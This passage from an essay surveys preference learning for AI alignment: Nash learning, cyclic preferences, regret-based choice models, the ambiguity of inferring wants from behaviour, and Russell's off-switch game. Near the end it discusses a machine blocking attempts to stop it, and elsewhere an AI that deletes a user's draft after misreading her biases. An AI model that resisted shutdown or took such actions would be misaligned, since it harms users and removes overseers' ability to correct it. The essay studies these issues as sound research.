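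*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as ordinary RLHF with the win rate as the reward, so in a sense each answer has a score again. But a win rate summarizes choices, and IPO doesn't assume that the win rate produced them. An answer's win rate also depends on the answers it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives a solution to IPO that depends explicitly on how developers sample the answers.

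### The Nash solution

A model trained against one opponent may do badly against others. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore look for a way of answering that holds up against any opponent. They first train a preference model, which takes two answers to a prompt and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Then they look for

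π* = arg max over π of ( min over π′ of P(π beats π′) )

Here π is a policy, which assigns a probability to each answer the language model might write. For each policy, the inner part finds the opponent π′ that does best against it. The outer part picks the policy whose worst result is best. Since both sides choose from the same policies, the solution wins at least half the time against every opponent, counting ties as half a win. It is a Nash equilibrium because if both sides use it, neither can do better by switching.

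In training, the language model and an opponent each write an answer, and the reward is the preference model's probability that the language model's answer is preferred. In the main algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution when the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

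### Three annotators in a circle

Guala's hiring committee shows where the method gives a different result. Suppose three annotators rank three poems:

- Annotator 1: A, B, C
- Annotator 2: B, C, A
- Annotator 3: C, A, B

Of three people, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues give the same example. To predict these two-thirds majorities, a Bradley-Terry model needs A to score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than B, B to score that much higher than C, and C to score that much higher than A. These three gaps add up to about 2.08, but they must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

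If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best fit is therefore a tie, with a prediction of 50 per cent for every pair. This is because, as Munos and colleagues prove, the best fit makes each answer's predicted win rate against the answers in the data equal its actual win rate. Each poem wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall.

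The Nash solution writes each poem a third of the time, and it is the only mixture that no other model can beat in more than half of comparisons. A model that always writes A loses two thirds of its comparisons to one that always writes C. Always writing B loses to A in the same way, and always writing C loses to B. A model that writes A half the time and the others a quarter each still loses to one that always writes C, which wins about 54 per cent of comparisons.

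If some pairs are compared more often than others, the Bradley-Terry model not only misses the cycle but can also get a majority preference backwards. Suppose the model that generates the training answers writes A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each. Most comparisons then involve A, which beats B and loses to C, so the best fit ranks C first, A second and B third. It predicts that people will pick C over B 72 per cent of the time, although two in three annotators prefer B. A preference model that takes both answers as input avoids this error, given enough data on each pair, because it can learn the result for B and C separately.

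Each of these annotators is consistent, so a cycle in pooled data is no evidence that any individual lacks a preference. A cycle could also come from one annotator whose own choices form a cycle, so a developer needs to know who made each choice to tell the two cases apart.

Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture also represents a divided population better than a single winner does. Suppose 34 people hold the first ranking and 33 hold each of the others. A then scores only slightly higher than B or C, but a model trained to maximise the score with no penalty always writes A, even though 66 of the 100 people prefer C to A. The Nash solution hardly changes, giving A and C 34 per cent each and B 32 per cent. A penalty makes the difference between the two methods much smaller. If the starting model writes all three equally often and λ = 0.1, a model trained on the score writes A only about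 1.3 times as often as C.

The Nash solution also protects minorities less than this example suggests. It mixes answers here because the preferences form a cycle. When one answer beats all the others and there is no penalty, it always produces that answer. With only the two goldfish poems, for instance, it produces A every time because A beats B in 75 per cent of comparisons, so the 25 people who firmly prefer B never get B.

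### Arrows in place of scores

A preference model that reads two answers together has to run once for every pair, which gets expensive when there are many answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce the cost by giving each answer a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two, which we can picture as an arrow on a flat surface. If A's arrow is (a₁, a₂) and B's is (b₁, b₂), the probability of choosing A over B is σ(s), with

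s = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of s, as it should. If every answer's second number is 1, s equals a₁ − b₁ and the model becomes Bradley-Terry. But three answers represented as arrows of length 0.89, spaced a third of a turn apart, reproduce the annotators' cycle exactly. With more numbers per answer, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on this approach by separating the cyclic part of preferences from the part that a ranking can represent.

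Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cycles they had constructed from qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It got every comparison right, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50 and 63 per cent. Any ranking of three options in a cycle gets at least one of its three comparisons wrong, so a model that relies on scores can get at most about 67 per cent right. The test confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't measure how often people's choices form cycles.

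On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, accuracy rose from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with a small base model, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent with a larger one. Part of this gain may come simply from the model being more flexible.

The researchers also trained language models with each kind of preference model. GPT-4-turbo then judged the language models' answers against its own. The table gives the results after the last of three rounds, for preference models with 2 or 8 billion parameters and two training algorithms, SPPO and GPO.

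| Setting | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, arrows | Adjusted for length, Bradley-Terry | Adjusted for length, arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

The arrows scored higher on the raw figures in all four settings, but lower in all four after the adjustment for length. Their models wrote longer answers, averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969 in the last row, so the raw gains may mostly reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers.

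Munos and colleagues' own experiment, on summarising text, is no more decisive. With a language model as the judge, their best Nash model beat an RLHF baseline 59.8 per cent of the time, but a version trained against itself won only 48.9 per cent of the time. They say they didn't intend the experiment to show that either approach is better.

### Representation and rationalizability

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a better language model can make a single score work worse, even though it can detect more of the differences between answers. A reward model scores its internal representation of each answer, so two answers with the same representation must get the same score. Finer representations preserve more of what annotators responded to, but they also separate answers that no single score can put in a consistent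 order.

Dong and colleagues split the reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, and the agreement cost comes from pooled choices that no score can reproduce, or "rationalize". For the three poems, predicting 50 per cent when the truth is two thirds adds about 0.057 to the loss per comparison. This is all agreement cost if the representation distinguishes all three poems, and all embedding loss if it treats A and C as the same.

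In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as representations became more detailed. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Each person's own joke ratings or sushi rankings can't form a cycle, so any cycle in those data must come from pooling different people's choices. Dong and colleagues also extend the result to DPO, as one would expect if DPO still relies on a score.

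The practical lesson is less clear, because a reward model with a finer representation doesn't have to use the extra detail, so its best possible total loss shouldn't be higher. Where the total rises, the cause must be how the developer fits or limits the scores. A coarse representation also leaves the reward model unable to represent a disagreement between annotators, without resolving that disagreement.

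We still don't know how often pooled choices form cycles. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Liu, Long and others that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That result must depend on assumptions about how people's rankings vary, because if 60 per cent of people rank the poems in the order A, B, C, there is no majority cycle however many people we ask. A single score can also fail to fit people's choices when there is no cycle. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time, Bradley-Terry implies that A beats C 90 per cent of the time, but the real figure may be 80.

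### One score for people who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator is or what she thinks "helpful" means. It shows that fitting one score to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the others.

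*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this rule can pass over an answer that beats every other one head to head. Suppose 51 people rank the poems A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 51 to 49. But B has the higher average win rate, at 74.5 per cent (49 against A and 100 against C) to A's 51, so the single score puts B first, whereas the Nash solution without a penalty is always to write A. A isn't obviously the better choice, since 49 people rank it last and nobody ranks B last.

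Neither approach accounts for how much people care. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, a minority of low-income students care a lot about hearing of Pell Grants, which are US government grants for students. Suppose 20 in 100 students are in this minority. An answer that mentions the grants benefits each of them by 10, but leaves the other 80 worse off by 1 each because they have more to read. If we can add up different people's gains and losses, mentioning the grants is better by 120. Yet 80 students pick the shorter answer, so a reward model scores it higher, and IPO and Nash learning also favour it.

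Dropping the score doesn't help here because the choices don't show how strongly each student felt. It would help more to know which students made which choices, or to let the system ask a student about her income. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* mentions versions of DPO that model a mixture of annotator types. These have more hidden scores than an ordinary reward model, since each type gets its own.

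### Whether dropping the score takes a side

A behaviourist might welcome these methods, because a table of how often people choose each answer over every other is a pattern in choice, and the developer doesn't have to say what produces it.

But using these methods doesn't commit anyone to the behavioural view. In the cycle example, Munos and colleagues give each annotator her own score for every answer, but the pool as a whole has none. Dong and colleagues also start by assuming that each annotator has hidden utilities. So someone who thinks preferences are states of mind can still use a pairwise model, because it is a more accurate record of evidence from many people. The arrows are hidden quantities too, though hardly anyone would claim that they exist in annotators' minds.

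The methods don't settle the dispute with the construction view either. Like the Bradley-Terry model, they have no equivalent of Ghafouri and colleagues' ∅, so they learn the same 50 per cent whether annotators are guessing or have firm preferences that split evenly.

These methods mostly leave open what a preference is, but they are less neutral about how to use one, because they train a system to win comparisons. If most annotators pick a confident answer over a correct one, a pairwise preference model can predict that choice accurately, and Nash learning will train the system to give the confident answer.

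## Whether wants can be separated from mistakes

A system trained to win comparisons learns people's mistakes as well as their wants. To leave the mistakes out, a developer needs a choice model, an assumed rule for how a person's wants turn into choices. One such rule, the Bradley-Terry model, treats mistakes as random slips that are more common when two answers are close in score, so it can't represent a mistake that most people make.

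*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we assume that she acts rationally apart from random slips, we might conclude that she wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. More probably, she underestimated the work, as people usually do. But assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. An AI system that attributed her late nights to a bias toward immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

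### Partial return and regret

When developers use RLHF for robots or games, annotators usually compare short stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a van driving. The standard choice model assumes that people tend to prefer the stretch with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards along it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the stretch falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point. When actions have predictable results,

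regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the total reward still to come from a given position if every later decision is the best one.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the task ends at a goal 10 steps from the start. One path goes three steps towards the goal and the other goes three steps away from it. V(start) is −10 for both.

| Path | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
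|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps towards the goal | −3 | −7 | −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0 |
| Three steps away from it | −3 | −13 | −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6 |

The partial return model predicts that people will split evenly between these paths. The regret model applies the same logistic formula to the difference in regret and predicts that 99.8 per cent will choose the path towards the goal.

Now suppose that 95 per cent choose it, and a developer has to infer the rewards from those choices. Both models predict this if the gap is ln 19, or about 2.94. The partial return model produces that gap if each step towards the goal is worth about 1 more than each step away. The regret model produces it if every step has a reward of about −0.49, whichever way it goes. The developer would therefore infer quite different rewards from the same choices, depending on the model.

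The partial return model's answer can lead to a system that never reaches its goal. If steps towards the goal are worth 0 and steps away are worth −1, the best plan is to walk straight there. But values of 1 and 0 fit the choices equally well, because adding 1 to every step raises both totals by 3. Then a system can walk back and forth forever, earning 1 for every two steps. Knox and colleagues point out that the partial return model also can't distinguish a reward of −1 per step from one of +1, although +1 would make the goal something to avoid. The regret model can, because the change alters which actions are best and therefore which paths people should prefer.

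The models also differ in how they account for luck. Someone who judges by partial return prefers a winning lottery ticket to no ticket, while someone who judges by regret thinks buying the ticket was a bad decision even if it won. People can probably judge either way, depending on what they think they are being asked.

### What the identifiability theorem proves

Knox and colleagues prove that if people follow the regret model, and a developer has unlimited choices between all possible pairs of paths, the same actions will be best under the best-fitting reward as under the true one. This is because a path has a regret of 0 if every action on it was the best available, and more than 0 otherwise. The paths that rank highest in people's choices are therefore made up entirely of best actions, so the developer can learn from them which actions are best in each situation.

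The partial return model offers no such guarantee. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risky action has the better average return if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. Someone who judges by partial return and makes no mistakes will prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so a developer can't learn from her choices whether the risk is worth taking. Occasional mistakes would help, because she would make them less often when the gap between two outcomes was larger. Someone who judges by regret would prefer the risky action if the prize was 11, even when it lost, and the safe one if the prize was 9.

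The theorem shows what a developer could learn from people if they follow the regret model, but it doesn't show that they do. It also requires them to recognise the best course of action. An annotator who can't tell that a confident answer is wrong doesn't know how far it falls short of the best one.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes real people better by teaching participants a delivery game. A van earned $50 by reaching its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the cost of each step by a dollar or two. The participants then compared pairs of short paths. After removing people who seemed not to have understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On choices not used to fit the models, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These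 losses correspond to giving people's actual answers probabilities of roughly 57, 54 and 50 per cent. The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

The regret model also needed less data than the partial return model to learn a reward that produced good driving, though both succeeded with enough data. The comparison was fair, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial return model.

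The researchers could run this test only because they knew the reward, having taught it to the participants. They also used it to identify mistakes, and discarded the data of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep. That was reasonable because everyone had learned that hitting a sheep cost $50 in the game. But a developer who asks people for their own preferences has no known reward to check their answers against.

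### Training annotators to fit the model

Developers can try to adapt people to the preference model instead of adapting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, they displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it. The other three experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. In the first of these, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities. In the next, they taught this in the delivery game but collected choices in a spaceship game. In the last, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

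The table compares each group with its control group. The last column compares how often a reward learned from each group's choices led to nearly optimal play.

| What the researchers did | Target model | Choices moved towards the target | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Taught it in the same game | Partial return | Yes | Worse |
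| Taught it in the same game | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Taught it in another game | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Taught it in another game | Regret | No | Better |
| Changed the question | Partial return | Slightly | Better |
| Changed the question | Regret | No clear change | Better |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The untrained group was also already following the regret model fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

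When the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the position each path left the van in, including any good or bad luck along the way. The shift towards that way of judging paths was too small to be statistically significant. The question also had an unintended effect, significantly shifting choices towards the regret model, which ignores luck.

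These experiments come close to improving measurement without changing what is measured. The reward was fixed, everyone had learned it, and the researchers could check whether they had recovered it. Training changed how people used the reward to compare paths. Even so, when people learned to calculate partial return, their choices fit the partial return model better but the reward learned from those choices was worse. The researchers attribute this to the model's identifiability problems, since getting annotators to agree with a bad model makes their choices more consistent without adding information about the reward.

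The effect of training is harder to identify when people are expressing their own preferences, because there is no taught reward to check their choices against. Suppose annotators learn to reward an answer for sound reasoning and ignore whether they enjoyed it. Their choices change, but they may still enjoy the same answers as before. If so, the training has changed what they are judging, and their choices are good evidence of which answers are well reasoned. If the training also changes which answers they choose to read in their own time, it has changed their preferences. A developer could test for this by comparing the choices that trained and untrained people make outside the job a few weeks later.

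Annotators may also change their answers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it better behaviour. Such choices are good evidence of how people want the system to behave, but not of what they would choose for themselves.

Most of the models so far are plausible accounts of how someone makes choices. If we allow implausible ones too, separating wants from mistakes becomes much harder.

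### The dieter and the cake

A woman who says she is on a diet eats cake whenever it is on her desk, but she walks home the long way to avoid passing a bakery. Most of us would say she wants to lose weight and gives in when the cake is in front of her.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, distinguish a person's reward function, which measures how much she values each action in each situation, from her planner, which is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour. Here are three for the dieter.

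| Planner | Reward for eating the cake or leaving it | Reward for the long way or the short way |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 or 0 | −1 or 0 |
| Indifferent: does what she does whatever the rewards | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0 |

On the rational reading, she loves eating cake at her desk and taking long walks. On the anti-rational reading, she hates both and always does what she hates. On the indifferent reading, she wants nothing and just behaves this way. The last two are absurd, but all three predict that she will eat the cake and take the long way home.

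Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and even then the same three combinations fit. For any reward function, some planner turns it into her behaviour. They add that whatever a system does on her behalf, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

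The Boltzmann rule for noisy choice contains a small version of this problem. If 75 per cent of choices favour poem A over poem B, the usual interpretation is that the rationality parameter β is 1 and A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's. But the choices would be the same if β were −1 and B's reward were 1.10 higher, which would describe someone who tends to pick the poem she likes less. Developers rule this out by requiring β to be positive, an uncontroversial assumption about people that doesn't come from the choices.

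### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't eliminate the absurd readings of the dieter.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that predicts everything the dieter does is 1,000 lines long. A few more lines turn it into the rational reading by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the program predicts and 0 to everything else, then picking the action with the highest reward. The other two readings also need only a few more lines. No explanation that reproduces her behaviour can be much shorter than 1,000 lines, so the absurd readings are close to the minimum length.

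Even if the shortest program for predicting a woman's behavior represents her as wanting to lose weight and being weak around cake, we can still use it only to calculate what she will do, then attach one of the absurd labels to the result. We can also reverse every reward in the sensible explanation and make the planner aim for low rewards instead of high ones. This gives an explanation of almost the same length, in which she wants to gain weight. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether a system that helps her should hide the cake or order more.

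An explanation's complexity depends on the programming language it is written in. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character, but only by already knowing which explanation is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any language that can express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the absurd ones. One of their arguments is that a full account of someone's biases contains many exact quantities that behaviour alone doesn't settle. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account has to include the size of that difference. They also note that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that a person's view of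 what is rational can change after a discussion. Their remaining argument, that thinkers have looked for a simple method for thousands of years without finding one, is weaker. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity doesn't rule out the mirror image of the sensible explanation.

This need not trouble a behaviourist. On her view, the rational reading just describes the dieter's choices as a utility function, and there is nothing further to discover. But then she can't call eating the cake a mistake without appealing to something else, such as the dieter's other choices. Infante and colleagues, who criticised the idea of an inner rational agent, would doubt that there is always one true reward to recover. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows only that if there is one, it can't be recovered from behaviour alone.

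People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone. The infants who expected a shape to take the straight path to its goal seem to have relied on such an assumption.

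### Ambiguities that do no harm

Not every ambiguity in a reward matters. We can add 100 to the value of both eating the cake and leaving it, as with the scores of the goldfish poems, and a system serving the dieter would normally act the same way. The walk to the goal was an exception because the system could choose how many steps to take, and so how many times to collect the extra reward.

A different kind of ambiguity matters but goes away with more data. Someone who has only seen the dieter choose between cake and fruit doesn't know whether she prefers cake to pie, but can find out by offering her both. Reversing both her reward and her planner creates an ambiguity that matters and doesn't go away. A system acting on the reversed reward would do the opposite of what it would do under the original, and no further choice she makes can rule the reversal out.

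Researchers who try to separate wants from mistakes must therefore add something to the choices. Their methods differ in what they add.

### Writing down the biases

The most direct method is to build the biases into the choice model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and may give too much weight to the present. It represents the second bias with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. Someone with k = 1 values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4 to her, so she prefers to wait for the $110.

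This can explain the dieter. Suppose cake gives her pleasure at once and harms her health a day later, and that k = 1. When the cake is on her desk, she counts all of the pleasure but only half of the harm. The day before, she counts half of the pleasure and a third of the harm. If she plans not to eat it but then does, the pleasure must be more than half the harm and less than two thirds of it. Under this model, her behaviour therefore implies that she would be better off without the cake, although it would otherwise suggest that she likes it.

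Evans and colleagues tested their model on someone walking through a small town to find lunch. In two of three episodes, the person ate at a doughnut shop. In the third, the person took a longer route to a vegetarian café, avoiding a route that passed the doughnuts. A model without discounting infers a preference for doughnuts from the two visits and treats the café trip as noise. The researchers' model, which includes discounting, gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation.

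Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent also thought the person preferred the café. That is barely more than half, but it shows that many people don't just count choices. In another experiment, people explained a single episode knowing nothing else about the walker. They often mentioned false beliefs, such as that someone who took the long route might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The three explanations they found most plausible were also the model's top three.

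Agreement with human judges shows that the model's assumptions match theirs, but it doesn't show what the walker wanted. Evans and colleagues recognise this and list a better standard as a priority for later research. Their method assumes that the developer has thought of the right biases. It also treats the undiscounted values as the real preference, so the dieter's plan from the day before counts for more than what she wants when she sees the cake. That may be right, but the discounting formula fits her behaviour equally well whichever of the two we call her real preference.

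Once a developer knows someone's bias, it can even help show what that person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person always moves away from a hole, whatever the rewards on offer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so her choice shows which reward she values more.

### Learning the biases

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn them from behaviour. They trained a neural network as the planner, which takes a reward and a situation and returns the actions a person would take. They then looked for the rewards that made the network's output best match the person's behaviour.

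Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that wants can't be separated from mistakes without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This rules out a planner that changes arbitrarily from one task to the next, but a person who always seeks high rewards still behaves the same way as one who always seeks low values of the opposite rewards. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that people are close to rational, or that the developer already knows what people want in some tasks and can learn their biases there.

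For the dieter, the second option might mean paying her to finish a dull task and counting how often she stops to look at her phone. If the developer is confident that she wants the money, he can treat each interruption as a mistake and learn something about how she handles temptation. Applying this to cake assumes that cake and her phone tempt her in the same way. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. In the delivery game, the researchers likewise knew the reward, so they could study how people expressed it.

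In tests on simulated people with known biases moving around a grid, learning the planner led to better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact method, and the resulting loss far outweighed the gain from learning the biases, even when the researchers supplied some of the rewards. Using exact planning with a slightly wrong model of rationality worked better. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so the loss might be smaller today, but researchers would still have to assume that people are nearly rational or know some of their wants in advance.

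### Mistakes that save effort

According to resource rationality, a theory that Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman set out in 2015, some apparent mistakes may be sensible ways of saving time and thought. An annotator who skims a long answer and misses an error may be making good use of limited attention. If people choose the best action given the time and effort that thinking takes, a developer who knows how much it takes can predict where their choices will go wrong without a separate list of biases.

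Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a version of this approach in which biases were the best policy in the environments where humans evolved. They accept that it could narrow down the possible planners, but think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. This objection is strong against explaining biases by ancestral environments, but weaker against the claim that annotators skim because checking takes effort, which doesn't depend on any assumption about evolution.

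Even under the modest claim, the developer has to find out whether annotators fail to check answers because checking takes time or because they care little about getting a true answer, for example by paying them for the extra time. But paying a dieter for time to think wouldn't show whether a craving for cake is a want or a mistake, because the dieter already has enough time.

### How long a choice takes

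Two people can make the same choice at very different speeds, but ordinary comparison data don't record how long each choice took. In a common psychological model of quick decisions, evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. It builds up faster when the preference is stronger, and a careless person has a lower threshold.

Response times can help distinguish a careful annotator with a weak preference from a careless one with a strong preference, even if both pick poem A 75 per cent of the time. If the careless annotator's preference is twice as strong and her decision threshold is half as high, the model predicts that she will take a quarter as long to decide. A developer could use her faster responses to infer a wider reward gap between the poems for her.

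This assumes that people spend most of the measured time deciding. When the answers are long, they spend much of it reading and some of it on breaks. A choice can also be slow because the person reads slowly or is checking facts. A developer would need to adjust for the length of the answers and each person's usual speed, and even then the model may not suit a judgement that takes ten minutes.

How quickly someone chooses is also better evidence of how strong a pull is than of whether to count it as a want. If the dieter reaches for the cake at once, she may love cake, or she may be giving in to a temptation she'll regret.

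### What people say and how they reason

The dieter could tell us that she wishes she hadn't eaten the cake. In everyday life this would usually settle the matter, and it is good evidence if we assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to her words too, because speaking is a kind of behaviour. The rational reading can be extended by assuming that she enjoys both eating cake and expressing regret. Believing her is therefore one of the assumptions a developer has to add, though that is not a serious reason to ignore what she says. There are also ordinary reasons for caution, since people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and participants in Wu's experiment gave reasons for choosing answers they had actually rejected.

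One could look past what people say to the reasoning behind their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is excellent and only an unlikely pair of cards would beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She stays in. She may want his money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. In this hand the two wants are opposed, and either explains her decision. If we could follow her reasoning and saw that she had worked out the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But someone studying her brain would first have to interpret which activity represented her chance of winning.

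### Inferences that people can edit

A more practical approach is to tell people what the model has inferred from their choices and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) developed a way to do this in *From Weights to Words*. They begin with the problem that options usually differ in many ways. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, we assume she chose it for the small classes, not because it comes earlier in the alphabet. An ordinary preference model lacks this common sense and can treat every difference as a possible reason for the choice.

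The researchers had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then reduce those reasons to ten general qualities. For films, these included emotional depth and the amount of action. For moral dilemmas, they included privacy and respect for tradition. Each quality corresponds to a direction in the numerical representation of the options. The preference model can then learn how much a person cares about each quality and describe the result in words.

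In one experiment, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable action in a dilemma. In another, 449 people chose which film to watch. Each person made 20 choices. One group only made choices. After each choice, the other two groups saw what the model inferred about three of the qualities, for example that the person liked emotional films. One of these groups could confirm or remove each inference, and the other could adjust it on a five-point scale.

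The table gives the change in how accurately the model predicted a person's other choices, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named qualities, against ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding "confirm or remove" to the named qualities | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding the five-point scale to the named qualities | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gains came from the named qualities, before anyone had edited anything. These qualities beat ten random directions, which is an easy standard, but they also did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most. Editing helped most when the model had seen only a few choices and less as it saw more, as one would expect if people's comments mainly fill gaps in the data.

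The exception is confirming or removing inferences about films, which didn't improve accuracy. Yet participants clearly preferred the profiles that used those edits, and more strongly than participants did with the dilemmas. The comparison isn't exact, because participants judged profiles made with the model's original settings, and the researchers chose the settings for the accuracy test afterwards. Still, people's approval of a description of their taste seems to be weak evidence that the description will predict their choices. Participants may have recognised the taste they would like to have, or just enjoyed seeing their corrections take effect.

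The method assumes that the language model has found the qualities people care about, and that people can tell whether an inference about themselves is right. The five-point scale was preset to the level the model had guessed. A participant with no firm view could leave it there, and the model would then treat its guess as confirmed.

The accuracy test also uses people's choices as the standard. Suppose the dieter used a similar system for food, and it inferred that she loved cake. She might change the setting to "indifferent" because she wanted the system to stop suggesting it. If she kept eating cake, her correction would make the system's predictions worse, and the test would count the correction as an error.

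## What a system should serve when choices and wants differ

If a dieter tells a food app to stop suggesting cake but keeps eating it, the app's developer must decide whether the app should suggest what she eats or what she says she wants to eat. Predicting her next meal more accurately won't help the developer decide.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes three general principles for machines that act on people's behalf: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Under these principles, the dieter's eating and her request would both count as evidence of her preferences.

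Designers have usually given a machine a fixed objective. Russell objects that people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly, so a capable machine may pursue the wrong objective and block attempts to stop it. Uncertainty about the objective matters only if the machine can still learn more about it. Otherwise, it may as well pursue the average of the possible objectives. But if a person can still object, the machine has a reason to let her.

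*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) works this out for the simplest case. A machine considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's payoff is whatever the result is worth to that person.

Suppose an assistant could move a woman's flight to an earlier day. It calculates a 0.6 probability that the change is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10.

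- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she always judges rightly.

Waiting is worth more because she stops the change only when it would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for someone who always judges correctly is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes of the action.

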